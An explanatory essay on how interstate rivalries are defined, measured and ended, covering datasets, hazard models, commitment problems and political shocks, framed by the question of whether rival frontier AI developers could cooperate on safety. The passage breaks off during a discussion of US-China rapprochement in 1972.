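# How Long-Running Rivalries End, and Whether Hostile AI Developers Can Cooperate on Safety

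## What counts as a rivalry between states, and as its end

States with a history of hostility toward each other fight most of the world's wars. *Defining and identifying strategic rivalries in world politics* (Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson, 2008) counts 75 wars since 1816, and in 58 of them, states that already regarded each other as enemies fought on opposite sides. The proportion is higher for the twentieth century (41 of 47 wars) and higher still after 1945 (21 of 23). Political scientists call this kind of hostile relationship a rivalry, and since the 1990s they have collected data on how rivalries begin, how long they last and what ends them.

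A newer question is whether hostile developers of artificial intelligence could learn anything from the answers. Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest existing level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Safety cooperation between them would mean joint testing, shared information, common standards or agreed limits meant to reduce the dangers of AI. Applying findings about states to these companies requires knowing what researchers counted as a rivalry and as its end. Researchers disagree about both, and some of their findings depend on which definitions they use.

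### Rivalry as a count of disputes

The basic unit in this research is the dyad, a pair of states studied as one relationship. Researchers count the militarized disputes within each dyad. A militarized dispute is an episode in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against the other, whether or not anyone dies. India and Pakistan have been in a militarized dispute, often a deadly one, for around 70 percent of the time since 1947, while most dyads have never had one.

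Diehl and Goertz, in *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, classified pairs of states by how often such disputes recur. One or two disputes make an isolated conflict, and at least six over at least 20 years make an enduring rivalry. A proto-rivalry falls between the two, with too few disputes or too short a span to count as enduring. For the years 1816 to 1992, they found 1,166 rivalries of all classes, of which 63 were enduring, including those between the United States and the Soviet Union, India and Pakistan, and Israel and its Arab neighbors. Enduring rivalries last 30 to 40 years on average, according to *The Rivalry Approach to the Democratic Peace*, a chapter of the same book.

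The count is useful because anyone with the list of disputes can reproduce it, and because it lets a researcher follow one pair of states through several decades. The same chapter emphasizes the second advantage. If a rivalry becomes calmer after one of the two states turns democratic, a researcher can compare those years with earlier years of the same rivalry, and most other things about the two states will have stayed the same. Comparing India and Pakistan with, say, Norway and Sweden doesn't provide that control.

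The count identifies rivalries by the conflict that rivalry is supposed to explain, so the finding that enduring rivals fight often partly follows from the definition. A dyad also cannot qualify as enduring until 20 years have passed, yet Klein, Goertz and Diehl (2006), in *The New Rivalry Dataset*, found that most of the wars within rivalries occur at or near the outset. The worst fighting may well be over by the time the classification applies, and nobody could have known during the first decade which class the dyad would end up in.

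### Rivalry as a perception

William Thompson, who co-wrote the war count above, has long argued for a different test. Under his test, two states are strategic rivals if their governments regard each other as threatening competitors and enemies, whether or not they have fought. To identify a rivalry, researchers read diplomatic history to see how officials described the other state, whether their diplomatic messages treated it as a threat, and whether they planned military exercises with it in mind. In *Strategic Rivalries in World Politics*, Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson (2008) worked with 173 such rivalries from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

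Two states count as rivals only if there is both competition and threat between them. Colaresi and colleagues give Israel and Lebanon as a case of threat without competition, because Israeli governments have worried about attacks from Lebanese territory but not much about the Lebanese army. France and Germany don't count as rivals after 1955 either, because they still competed for leadership in Europe but no longer saw each other as a danger to national security.

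The two methods classify the United States and Haiti differently. Klein and his co-authors list the pair as a rivalry because their disputes are on record. Thompson's list omits them. Cox (2010), in *Why Enduring Rivalries Do—or Don’t—End*, explains the omission by noting that the United States occupied Haiti because of its other interests in Haitian politics, not because anyone in Washington saw Haiti as a threat.

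The opposite gap may be more important for a study of how hostility subsides. A list based on disputes would miss some of the best-managed rivalries, in which two governments expect violence from each other but avoid it. The *CBM Dataset Manual*, a guide to data on confidence-building measures from the University of Tübingen, gives this as a reason for preferring Thompson's list, since a pair of states that kept the peace through such measures would never enter a dataset built on disputes.

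Colaresi and his co-authors rightly insist on judging rivalry by how decision-makers saw things at the time, but this is hard to do when the outcome is known. A historian who reads the diplomatic record of 1910 knows what happened in 1914, and may find enmity more readily in pairs of states that later went to war. Their figure of 58 wars in 75 is therefore probably slightly too high. It also counts a war once if any two strategic rivals faced each other in it, so it does not mean that rivals made up three quarters of all the pairs of states that fought.

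Researchers have revised both families of data several times.

| Dataset | What puts a dyad on the list | Years | Rivalries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diehl and Goertz | Militarized disputes | 1816–1992 | 1,166 (63 enduring) |
| Klein and colleagues | Militarized disputes that belong to one linked conflict | 1816–2001 | 290 |
| Colaresi and colleagues | Governments' perceptions | 1816–2000 | 173 |
| Thompson and Dreyer | Governments' perceptions | 1494–2010 | 197 |

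Klein and his co-authors get a much lower total than 1,166, mainly because they exclude pairs of states with only one or two disputes. They also ask whether the disputes form one continuing conflict, which the older count left largely implicit. In a 2012 handbook, Thompson and David Dreyer went back to 1494 and recorded what each rivalry was about. The main issue was territory in 45 percent, relative influence in 33 percent, and ideology in 15 percent. In the remaining 7 percent, all in Africa, neighbors interfered in each other's internal affairs. The newest version of this list is in *Analyzing strategic rivalries in world politics*, by Thompson, Sakuwa and Hosur Suhas, and a published data file of the list has 264 entries running to 2020.

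The lists of rivalries do not overlap much. Cox reports a comparison of six datasets in which just 23 rivalries appeared in all six. Depending on the definition, the number of rivalries ranges from 34 to 290. Cox also warns that changing the period under study can be enough to produce contradictory conclusions about what ends rivalries. A finding that holds on both a dispute-based list and a perception-based one is therefore much more credible than a finding from either alone.

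### Recognizing an end

Under Thompson's approach, a rivalry ends, or reaches "termination", when the governments stop seeing each other as threatening competitors. Colaresi and his co-authors use this approach to date the end of the Cold War, at least from the American side, to when the Soviet Union no longer seemed very competitive or very threatening. Researchers who count disputes instead record a termination after a long period, typically a decade or more, without a militarized dispute. They then date the end to around the time of the last dispute.

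The last dispute in a rivalry looks like any other when it happens. Peru and Ecuador fought a war on the Cenepa River in 1995, in a border dispute that went back to the 1820s, and then negotiated a compromise that gave Peru the boundary it wanted and Ecuador access to the Amazon Basin. A dataset using a ten-year rule could not have recorded the rivalry's end before 2005, and the military maneuvering that followed the war would push the date later still. Colaresi and his co-authors thought a return to intense conflict unlikely, but conceded in a footnote that events often contradict such statements.

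With a shorter waiting period, researchers could declare a rivalry over sooner, but they would be wrong more often. Their list of incidents between the two Koreas shows none between the hijacking of a South Korean plane in 1958 and a shooting on the demilitarized zone in 1966. A researcher who required only five quiet years would have declared that rivalry over shortly before the commando raid on the South Korean presidential palace in 1968. A longer waiting period reduces this risk but leaves more recent cases undecided. Rivalries can also resume after a very long wait. Greece and Turkey fought four wars between 1897 and 1922 and settled their differences in the 1930s, when larger threats emerged, but by the late 1950s they were threatening each other again over Cyprus.

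When a rivalry stops and later resumes, researchers can count it as one interrupted rivalry or as two separate ones. The choice is a matter of convention, but it affects the results. Echevarria (2026), in *What is Strategic Rivalry?*, treats the rivalry between the United States and China as having stopped in 1972 and resumed in 1996, and the one between the United States and Russia as having stopped with the Soviet collapse and resumed after 2007. Counted this way, each pair of states provides one example of a rivalry ending, while a researcher who treated the quiet years as a pause would count none.

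A rivalry can also end without reconciliation. Echevarria sorted 138 strategic rivalries that ended after 1815. In 76 of them (55 percent), hostility wound down without either side losing its ability to compete. In the other 62, one side lost that ability and acknowledged it, 48 times through military defeat or an economic or political collapse and 14 times by giving up without a fight. A model that estimates what makes rivalries end will mix these outcomes unless its builder separates them, and a factor that makes rivalries end sooner might do so by ruining one side.

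### Rivalries that have not ended yet

Some rivalries are still running when a dataset stops. These cases are called censored, because the researcher knows the rivalry's minimum length but not when it ends. In Thompson and Dreyer's list, for example, the rivalry between Colombia and Venezuela is one of the ten longest, running from 1831 to 2010, but 2010 is only the year the list stops.

Excluding rivalries that were still running when the data ended would make the typical rivalry look shorter than it is, because long rivalries are the most likely to be still running. Treating the last year of data as the end of these rivalries would also understate their length. *Event History Modeling*, by Box-Steffensmeier and Jones, illustrates the problem with a set of 520 military interventions. Of the ten it prints, four were still going on when the data stopped on December 31, 1988. One of these,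 the American intervention in Panama, has a recorded length of 274 days, which is only a minimum.

Echevarria's tally covers 138 rivalries that have ended, 55 percent of them in peace. He concludes that a rivalry is only slightly more likely than not to end in peace, but the tally leaves out rivalries that are still running. Those may differ from the rest, most obviously in having resisted whatever ended the others. The 55 percent therefore describes how past rivalries ended and is not a forecast for India and Pakistan.

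The standard remedy is a hazard model. The hazard is the chance that a rivalry ends in a given year, provided that it has survived until then. If T is the year in which a rivalry ends, then

h(t) = Pr(T = t, given that T ≥ t).

Suppose 50 rivalries reach their thirtieth year and two of them end during it. The hazard for that year is 2/50, or 4 percent. Rivalries that ended earlier are no longer in the denominator. A censored rivalry stays in the denominator for as long as the researcher can observe it and then drops out, so the researcher doesn't have to guess its end date.

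The model then relates the hazard to conditions that may vary from year to year, such as a change of regime or a political shock (a sudden large change in the international system or inside a state). In a common version, each condition multiplies the hazard. If a change of regime doubles it, a rivalry that had a 4 percent chance of ending this year now has an 8 percent chance. That is a large effect, but 92 of 100 such rivalries would still continue into the next year.

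Scott Bennett, in *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration* (1998), applied a model of this kind to 63 enduring rivalries. He used the Weibull form, in which the hazard changes with the age of the rivalry:

h(t) = λp·t^(p−1).

Here λ sets the general level and depends on the conditions under study, while the exponent p determines the effect of age. Age makes no difference if p equals 1. If p is above 1, older rivalries are more likely to end in any given year than younger ones, and Bennett found a strong effect of this kind.

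Cox notes that Bennett, in this article, did not treat two states as rivals until they had had the required number of disputes. This removes at least a good part of the concern that the definition produced the result. If the clock had started at the first dispute, no enduring rivalry could have ended in its early years, because two states that stopped fighting so soon would never have entered the dataset. The hazard would have started at zero and could only have risen. Other results in the article are less secure. Bennett reports that the findings on political shocks and security concerns change with the way one measures them, and 63 cases, some of them censored, are not many for estimating the effects of half a dozen conditions at once.

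### An end to fighting is not friendship

Two governments that go ten years without a dispute may have become allies, or they may still loathe each other but have stopped acting on it. Counting disputes can't distinguish these cases. Peace researchers describe the difference with older terms, which Goertz, Diehl and colleagues (2023) trace to Johan Galtung. Negative peace is the absence of physical violence, while positive peace also requires the absence of social injustice.

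Goertz, Diehl and Alexandru Balas built a scale around this idea in their 2016 book *The Puzzle of Peace*, and Diehl, Goertz and Gallegos (2021), in *Peace data*, revised it. It places the relationship between two states at one of five levels:

- severe rivalry
- lesser rivalry
- negative peace
- warm peace
- security community, in which neither state considers war with the other a possibility

On such a scale, termination is a move out of the two lowest levels, which still leaves the states far from friendship. Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979 and have kept it, but with little warmth on either side, so negative peace describes their relationship well. France and Germany have reached the top level. Israel and Syria are an example of de-escalation, a lasting fall in hostile acts between rivals that may or may not lead to termination. They signed a disengagement agreement in the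 1970s that was still in force in 2005, and their rivalry became less intense, but they never made peace.

The revised data cover 1900 to 2015. According to the summary that Our World in Data reproduces with them, rivalries declined over that period and security communities became more common. The scale also sets a more realistic target for cooperation between enemies, because many of the rivalries that the rivalry datasets count as ended reached only negative peace.

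All these measures require violence or a perceived military threat, so no pair of companies could count as rivals under them. Diehl and Goertz accept that rivalries without violence can exist, for instance between economic competitors, but leave them out of their data. Thompson's approach can include pairs of states that have never fought, but Colaresi and his co-authors still require each side to see the other as an actual or potential military threat. That is why France and Germany leave their list in 1955, although the two were still competing. Any conclusions about AI developers therefore have to be drawn from these data by analogy.

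## How rivalries begin and why they last

Most pairs of states that get into a militarized dispute do not become lasting enemies. Only about 5 percent of the rivalries that Diehl and Goertz counted became enduring. Political scientists have two main accounts of how those few pairs became lasting enemies. In one, the states become enemies quickly and stay that way until something upsets the relationship. In the other, enmity builds up from one dispute to the next. The second account gives governments more reason to hope that restraint in the early disputes will keep them from becoming rivals.

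### Quick to form or slow to build

Diehl and Goertz took their model from evolutionary biology. In the early 1970s the paleontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould argued that species stay much the same for long periods and change in short bursts, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. In Diehl and Goertz's model, a rivalry between two states forms quickly, often around the time of a political shock, then settles at a stable level of hostility, and eventually ends abruptly.

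Diehl and Goertz call the stable level the "basic rivalry level". Individual disputes can be much more or less severe, but their average severity doesn't change much. India and Pakistan fought wars in 1965 and 1971 and had much calmer years in between. On this view, the calm years were ordinary variation rather than progress. Likewise, after an unusually severe crisis, the next dispute will probably be milder even if nobody intervenes, so a mediator who arrives at the worst moment can easily get credit for a return to normal.

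Paul Hensel developed the main alternative in *The Evolution of Interstate Rivalry* (1996). He objected that most researchers identified rivalries after the fact and so could say little about how two adversaries became rivals. He followed pairs of states from one confrontation to the next and found that the more disputes a pair has had, the more likely further conflict becomes and the more their confrontations tend to escalate. Whether another dispute follows also depends on how the last one ended, what it was about, the balance of capabilities and whether both states are democracies. But these factors are less likely to end a rivalry that already has a long history, which Hensel describes as "locked in".

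Hensel (1999), in *An Evolutionary Approach To the Study of Interstate Rivalry*, argues that particular features of past confrontations can speed up or reverse the movement toward rivalry, so he does not think lock-in is inevitable. Diehl and Stinnett (2001), in *The Path(s) to Rivalry*, call this kind of explanation behavioral because it rests on what the two states do in their early confrontations. They contrast it with structural explanations, which rest on the conditions the two states face.

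It is hard to tell from dispute records whether each dispute makes another more likely, because lasting differences between pairs of states can produce the same pattern. Suppose 1,000 pairs have each had one dispute. For 900 of them, the chance of another is always 20 percent. The other 100 have a contested border, and their chance is always 90 percent. About 270 pairs (27 percent) will have a second dispute. Pairs with contested borders make up a third of those 270, so 43 percent of the 270 go on to a third dispute, and 68 percent of those go on to a fourth. The recurrence rate rises with each dispute, even though no dispute affects the chance of the next.

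Hensel's models control for several of the differences between pairs of states that could exaggerate the effect of one dispute on the next. They can't control for everything that makes some pairs more quarrelsome than others, so the true effect is probably weaker than it appears.

*Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration* finds that older rivalries are more likely to end in any given year than younger ones, which also seems to conflict with lock-in. Both could be true, because Bennett doesn't measure a rivalry's age from its first dispute. Conflict might become harder to avoid over the first half-dozen disputes, and the rivalry might then slowly weaken. A strictly stable level of hostility would fit Bennett's result less well, unless whatever ends rivalries becomes more likely as they age.

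Case studies have not settled whether the basic rivalry level model or the evolutionary model better explains rivalries. *Evolution in Domestic Politics and the Development of Rivalry* (Hensel, 2001) examines Bolivia and Paraguay, which fought a war over the Chaco region from 1932 to 1935. Hensel traces this kind of conflict to political parties and other domestic groups that choose to draw attention to existing hostility with a foreign enemy, and finds that disputed territory and a long history of conflict make it worse. Hensel, who proposed the evolutionary model, concludes that the evidence supports both.

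### Could it be chance?

Erik Gartzke and Michael Simon raised a more basic objection in their 1999 article *Hot Hand*. The title refers to the belief that a basketball player who has just scored a few times is more likely to score again. Players who score at random also have streaks, and people tend to see a pattern in them. Gartzke and Simon argued that runs of disputes between two states may arise in the same way, without any rivalry process connecting them. A researcher who searches thousands of pairs of states for those with the most disputes will find some that had many only by chance.

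How much chance could explain depends on how often a pair of states gets into disputes to begin with. If disputes occur independently at a constant rate, and m is the average number in 20 years, the probability of six or more is

P(N ≥ 6) = 1 − Σ e^(−m)·m^k / k!, summed over k = 0 to 5.

If disputes occur at random, a pair of states that averages one dispute in 20 years has about a 0.06 percent chance of having six or more in that time. For a pair that averages three, the chance is about 8 percent. Most pairs of states have never had a militarized dispute, so the typical average is far below one, and chance alone would almost never produce six disputes between such a pair.

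The chance explanation therefore works only if some pairs of states have much higher underlying rates of dispute than others, and that difference needs explaining. The obvious candidates, such as contested territory and governments that regard each other as threats, are a large part of what researchers mean by rivalry. The content of the disputes also counts against pure chance. India and Pakistan keep clashing over Kashmir, and Klein and his co-authors found hundreds of rivalries made up of linked disputes. The chance objection does not apply in the same way to Thompson's list, which is based on perceptions.

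Gartzke and Simon's argument is a bigger problem for Hensel's account than for Diehl and Goertz's. Hensel's account requires each dispute to affect the next, whereas disputes that vary randomly around a stable rate are close to what Diehl and Goertz's basic rivalry level would produce.

The objection also matters for research on how rivalries end. A pair of states that reached six disputes partly through bad luck will probably have fewer in the following decades, which looks like a termination in the data. Any event shortly before the drop, such as a change of leader or a peace conference, may then look like its cause.

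### Few rivalries visibly fade out

If rivalries ended gradually, hostility should decline over the last few disputes. In chapter 10 of *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, Diehl and Goertz found this pattern in only about 12.6 percent of enduring rivalries, or roughly eight of the 63. They take this as support for punctuated equilibrium.

The result is informative about disputes but much less so about relations between the two governments. An enduring rivalry may have as few as six disputes in 20 years, or about one every three years. If the real risk of a dispute halved during the last six years, the expected number in those years would fall from about two to about one, and no statistical test could distinguish that from chance. Chance can also make disputes appear to become milder. If six disputes differ in severity but follow no trend, the last two will be the two mildest in one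 case out of 15.

Dispute data also leave out everything that happens below the level of a military threat. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev held four summits between 1985 and mid-1988, and in 1987 they signed a treaty to eliminate their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. None of this would appear in a list of disputes, so a researcher with only that list could miss several years of improving relations and conclude that the Cold War ended suddenly.

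One remedy is event data, which researchers produce by coding news reports of what governments say and do to each other, including friendly acts. In a 1996 conference paper, *What Do They Do When They Aren't Fighting?*, Hensel proposed adding such data to the study of rivalry. With more frequent observations, researchers could check whether rivalries really end abruptly or relations gradually improve first. Until then, the 12.6 percent supports only the narrower conclusion that the last disputes of a rivalry are usually no milder than the earlier ones. Observers who wait for milder disputes as a sign that a rivalry is ending will therefore usually recognize the end too late.

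### Rivals that used to be partners

There is better evidence that rivalries can begin abruptly. In *Only Friends Can Betray You*, Saunders (2021) found that between 1950 and 2005, a state that went through dramatic political change was most likely to form new rivalries with its close partners. This is a problem for any theory that enmity must build up over many disputes, because close partners usually have few past disputes.

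Saunders attributes the pattern to the interests that partners share. A government may depend on a friendly state for military bases, trade or help against a common enemy, and a revolution in that state puts all of this at risk. The more important the shared interests are, the more the government stands to lose.

In experiments, people who prefer a certain gain of $500 to a coin flip for $1,000 would often rather risk losing $1,000 on a coin flip than accept a certain loss of $500. Saunders expects leaders to take similar risks to avoid losses. The former partner's leaders see themselves as losing something they had, so they take risks to get it back. The new leaders already regard what they have won as their own, so they take risks to keep it.

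The United States and Cuba, for example, remained enemies for decades after each government took a large risk to protect what it thought it was entitled to. American companies owned much of the Cuban economy before the revolution of 1959, and the new government expropriated them. In 1961 the United States organized an invasion by Cuban exiles, which failed within days. The following year Fidel Castro's government accepted Soviet nuclear missiles on the island, which brought the United States close to invading.

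*Only friends can betray you* compares pairs of states. Its result doesn't mean that revolutions usually turn partners into rivals, since new rivalries are rare for any pair. Data on when rivalries began also can't show how leaders weighed risks, because the same pattern could appear if leaders soberly calculated that a new regime would not honor the old one's promises. The evidence that upheaval endangers close partnerships is therefore stronger than the evidence for the psychology behind it. The finding may still suggest something about other kinds of organization, including companies whose founders once worked together, as Anthropic's did at OpenAI.

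### What keeps a rivalry going

Rivalries can last for decades even though they are expensive for both sides. *Understanding Rivalry*, the opening chapter of Cox's book, describes rivals as states that have failed to find bargaining space, meaning a range of terms that both would accept. But two governments can also fail to agree when such terms exist, and most explanations of lasting rivalries are about why that happens.

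Most measures that make one state safer make its rival less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. A state that moves tanks to the border to deter an attack can also use them to attack, so its rival responds with tanks of its own. Both end up spending more without being any safer.

The dilemma also makes it hard for either government to find out that the other is only afraid. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be aggressive or frightened, and that aggressive states arm 90 percent of the time and frightened ones 80 percent. If the rival arms, the probability that it is aggressive rises only from 50 to 53 percent (0.45 divided by 0.85). The government therefore stays afraid, and two states with no wish to attack each other could keep arming for a very long time.

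Not all rivalry is misunderstanding, though. *Learning and the Evolution of Enduring International Rivalries*, by Mor and Maoz, presents a game-theoretic model in which a government's preferences depend on whether it is satisfied with the status quo and whether it believes it can change or defend that status quo. The two sides learn about each other as the game goes on, but this does not necessarily promote peace. A government that correctly learns its rival is dissatisfied and strong enough to act has good reason to stay hostile.

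Even governments that understand each other perfectly may be unable to settle, because neither can trust the other to keep a deal later. James Fearon explained this **commitment problem** in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). It arises mainly when power shifts between the two sides.

Two states, A and B, dispute territory worth 100 to each of them. Today they are evenly matched. If they fought, each would have a 50 percent chance of winning all the territory and would lose 10 in the fighting, so war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each. An even split is worth 50 to each, so both prefer it to war. But B is growing, and in ten years it will have an 80 percent chance of winning. War will then be worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 to B, so B will no longer accept an even split.

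B can promise today to respect the even split forever, but once it is stronger, it will do better by demanding at least 70, which leaves A with 30 or less. If A cares mostly about the long run, it would rather fight now for an expected 40 than rely on the promise. Even if B is sincere today, A has to worry about B's incentives in ten years, when B may also have a different government.

A state in A's position often doesn't start a war. It may instead refuse to settle, keep its army on the border and try to slow its rival's growth. If it does, the rivalry continues.

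Some rivalries last because a settlement would shift the balance of power, and each side has little reason to trust a promise that its rival could break for a lasting advantage. India and Pakistan have kept troops on the Siachen Glacier in Kashmir since 1984, at heights where cold and avalanches have killed more soldiers than combat has. Both would save lives and money by leaving, but India holds the higher ground, and its commanders fear that Pakistani troops would occupy it after a withdrawal and be very hard to dislodge.

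**Organizational habit.** Armies and intelligence agencies plan years ahead. After a decade of preparing against one enemy, an army has bases along the shared border, equipment suited to the terrain there and officers who built their careers on knowing that enemy. Policy then tends to stay the same unless a leader works to change it, and leaders who seek better relations with an enemy may lose support at home. This would help explain why hostility settles at a stable level.

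Habit is probably the weakest of these causes on its own. By 1930 the American and British governments had long stopped treating each other as enemies, but that year the American military approved War Plan Red, a plan for war with the British Empire that included an invasion of Canada. Military planners had kept preparing for the war, but this didn't revive the rivalry.

**Links between rivalries.** A state with two rivals may be unable to reassure one of them while it arms against the other. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and its prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, cited both China and Pakistan when he justified the tests to President Clinton. Whatever part China played in India's decision, the weapons could also be used against Pakistan, which tested its own later that month.

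Allies can also make peace harder. The Arab League suspended Egypt for ten years after it signed a peace treaty with Israel in 1979. Syria, whose rivalry with Israel began at the same time as Egypt's, could see that it risked similar treatment if it made a separate peace. Relations with other states can sometimes encourage peace instead, as when larger threats helped bring Greece and Turkey together in the 1930s.

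These links between rivalries also weaken the statistics. Several of Israel's rivalries with its neighbors began with the same war in 1948, and events in one affected the others. The 63 enduring rivalries therefore provide less information than 63 independent ones would, and a model that treats them as independent will overstate the strength of the evidence.

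## Whether political shocks end rivalries

Fear, habit and commitment problems can sustain a rivalry for decades, so something has to interrupt them before the rivalry can end. In Diehl and Goertz's model, a political shock does this by making the old policy hard to continue. If the model is right, peace initiatives should follow an upheaval, because they are mostly wasted in ordinary years. Most of the theory's seemingly overwhelming support in the basic counts disappears on closer inspection, at least for the ends of rivalries.

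### What counts as a shock

Diehl and Goertz code world wars, large changes in territory and rapid shifts in the distribution of power as shocks to the whole international system. They code independence, civil war, regime change and democratization as shocks inside one state. They give each shock a ten-year window and count a rivalry that begins or ends within it as having done so with a shock.

The long window allows for delayed effects. France and Germany, for example, left Thompson's list of rivals in 1955, ten years after the end of the war that had transformed their relations.

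Diehl and Goertz also think of a shock as a window of opportunity that governments may or may not use, so they consider it necessary but not sufficient for a rivalry to end. For example, Pakistan lost a war to India in December 1971 and, with it, East Pakistan, which had more than half of the country's population and became Bangladesh. Few states have had a larger shock. The two governments agreed at Simla the following summer to settle their differences peacefully, but they left Kashmir unresolved and the rivalry continued.

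In *The Initiation and Termination of Enduring Rivalries*, Goertz and Diehl (1995) had already compared the dates of shocks with the dates on which rivalries began and ended. They called shocks a "modest necessary condition" for both, with the strongest effects for world wars, civil wars and independence. But a condition is either necessary or not, and one rivalry that ended without a shock would refute the claim. A weaker claim, that few rivalries end without a shock, is more plausible. But it could be true only because shocks are so common that most rivalries would end near one by chance.

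### How often a shock would be there anyway

In their book, Diehl and Goertz found that 60 of the 63 enduring rivalries began with a shock and 57 ended with one. The figure for endings is misleading because they observed only 26 endings. The other 37 rivalries had no observed end when the data stopped in 1992.

Diehl and Goertz also code a shock to the international system from 1989 to 1992, when the Cold War ended and the Soviet Union collapsed. A rivalry that "ends" only because the data stop in 1992 therefore automatically ends with a shock. Of the 26 endings they did observe, 20 came with a shock. The other 37 of the 57 cases counted in favor of the theory are the 37 censored rivalries, including the one between India and Pakistan, which had not ended.

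Whether even 20 out of 26 (77%) is a lot depends on how often a pair of states would be within ten years of a shock anyway. Diehl and Goertz also looked at the years before each rivalry began. No rivalry started in 815 of those years, and 648 of the 815 (80%) fell within ten years of a shock.

| What Diehl and Goertz counted | Total | In a shock window | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginnings of rivalries | 63 | 60 | 95.2% |
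| Endings, including censored cases | 63 | 57 | 90.5% |
| Endings they observed | 26 | 20 | 76.9% |
| Earlier years in which no rivalry began | 815 | 648 | 79.5% |

If 79.5 percent of years fell in a shock window and shocks had nothing to do with endings, about 21 of the 26 endings would still fall in one. The actual number was 20, so by this comparison the endings were no more closely connected with shocks than randomly chosen years would be.

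The share is so high because the windows are long and there are two states in every pair. Suppose that each state has a 5 percent chance per year of a civil war, a change of regime or some other internal shock. The chance that at least one of the two has had one in the past ten years is

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64.

Even without counting world wars, 64 percent of years would fall in a window after a shock. With a two-year window, only 19 percent would, so a shock shortly before an ending would be much better evidence that shocks end rivalries. But this window would miss any shock that took longer to have an effect.

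The check doesn't prove that shocks are irrelevant, partly because 26 endings are too few to reliably detect a moderate effect. Even if 24 of them had come with a shock, chance alone would produce a result at least that high about 8 percent of the time.

Another problem is that the base rate of 79.5 percent describes pairs of states before they became rivals. Endings should be compared with years in which a rivalry continued, and shocks may have been less common in those years. If only half of those years fell in a shock window, chance would produce a result as high as 20 out of 26 only about 0.5 percent of the time. The base rate is a good reason not to accept 57 out of 63 as evidence, but it can't establish the true effect of shocks on endings.

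Unlike the endings, the beginnings of rivalries are concentrated in shock windows. Of the 63 rivalries, 60 began in one, whereas the base rate of 79.5 percent predicts about 50. The probability of 60 or more at that rate is about 0.04 percent. Some of this excess is automatic, though. Two states can't be rivals until both exist, and independence counts as a shock, so any rivalry that starts soon after independence starts in a shock window. India and Pakistan, for example, became independent in August 1947 and were fighting over Kashmir by October. Such a pair has no earlier years to contribute to the base rate. Independence also matters for substantive reasons. Mansour and Thompson note in *A Theory of Shock and Rivalry* that new states often start out with disputed boundaries.

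Diehl and Goertz also compared how often each type of shock came before a turning point in a rivalry and how often it came after. A shock that causes turning points should be more common before them. Regime change came before the turning point in 42.9 percent of the 63 rivalries and after it in 46.0 percent, a difference of two rivalries, so this comparison found no sign that regime change causes turning points.

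This method is useful because it compares each pair of states with itself. Its weakness is that rivalry can cause shocks. Argentina's military government, for example, fell after losing the Falklands War to Britain in 1982. If rivalries often bring down governments, regime change will be common in the later years for that reason, and the comparison will understate the effect of regime change on rivalries.

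### Testing shocks together with other causes

Shocks also often coincide with other things that could end a rivalry, and simple counts can't separate their effects. Suppose only regime change matters, so that a rivalry has a 10 percent chance of ending in a year with a recent regime change and a 2 percent chance in any other year. If half of the years that follow a world war have a recent regime change, but only a tenth of other years do, rivalries will end at a rate of 6 percent a year after world wars and 2.8 percent a year at other times. World wars would seem to roughly double the chance of an ending, even though they make no difference once regime change is accounted for.

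*Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration* puts the competing explanations into one hazard model. Bennett treats the end of a rivalry as the outcome of bargaining between leaders who have several goals, so explanations based on shocks, security and domestic politics could all be partly right. The model includes shocks, security concerns, the importance of the disputed issue, democracy, democratization and regime change. It also compares years in which rivalries ended with years in which they could have ended but didn't, which the base-rate check does not do.

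Bennett found that domestic politics and the importance of the disputed issue were the most likely causes of termination. Cox interprets the results as showing that polity change, a change in a state's political institutions, was one of the most significant factors. The evidence for shocks and security concerns was weaker, since their apparent effects depended on how Bennett measured them. Some relationships also seemed to differ between rivalries before and after the Second World War, so even the more robust findings may not hold in every period.

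Shocks could still matter despite this result. If a world war brings down a government and the new government ends the rivalry, a model that controls for regime change will attribute the ending to the new government and little or nothing to the war, even though the war was an earlier cause. Bennett's results do undermine the idea that a shock ends a rivalry whatever happens in domestic politics. They also conflict with the before-and-after figures for regime change, so changes of government should be examined as a cause in their own right.

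The end dates of rivalries are another problem. *Measuring Rivalry Termination, 1816-1992* (Bennett 1997) argues that a long period without disputes usually gives the wrong end date, because it doesn't identify when the two states settled what they were fighting about. Bennett therefore used public documents and statements to find the settlement, and also required an absence of disputes. Applying this method to Goertz and Diehl's list changed some of the dates significantly, and a model of termination then produced different results. Changing an end date by a few years can move a shock into or out of the ten-year window.

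Later studies used other lists and other definitions of change. In *Shocks to the System*, Colaresi (2001) examined rivalries between great powers and expected global wars to push states both into and out of rivalry. More of these rivalries ended when capabilities were becoming more evenly spread among the great powers, and fewer ended when capabilities were becoming concentrated. Beginnings were not related to these shifts in the expected way. This is roughly the reverse of the pattern in Diehl and Goertz's counts, where beginnings exceed the base rate and endings don't. But the balance between great powers can take decades to change, so Colaresi's result is better evidence that slow shifts in power matter than that sudden shocks do.

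Prins and Daxecker (2007), in *Committed To Peace*, found that rivalries on Thompson's list were more likely to end after a change toward democracy. Rivalries were also shorter when both states belonged to international organizations with procedures for settling disputes. The results were similar on Diehl and Goertz's list, so they don't depend on one definition of rivalry. Prins and Daxecker argue that these institutions reduce the commitment problem by making promises harder to break. But governments that are improving their relations may also be more willing to join such organizations together, so shared membership may be partly a result of reconciliation.

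### The United States and China in 1972

The rivalry between the United States and China is a hard case for the theory because it ended in 1972 without any of the shocks that Diehl and Goertz count. The two countries had fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953 and had come close to war over islands near Taiwan in 1954–55 and 1958. No world war or wave of new states came shortly before 1972, and Mao Zedong, who had sent Chinese troops into Korea, still led China.

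Relations between China and the Soviet Union, however, had become much worse. In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought over Zhenbao, a small island in a river on the border. That August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear facilities. Mao had meanwhile asked four senior marshals to assess the danger. They concluded that the Soviet Union was a greater threat than the United States, and one of them, Chen Yi, suggested high-level talks with Washington.

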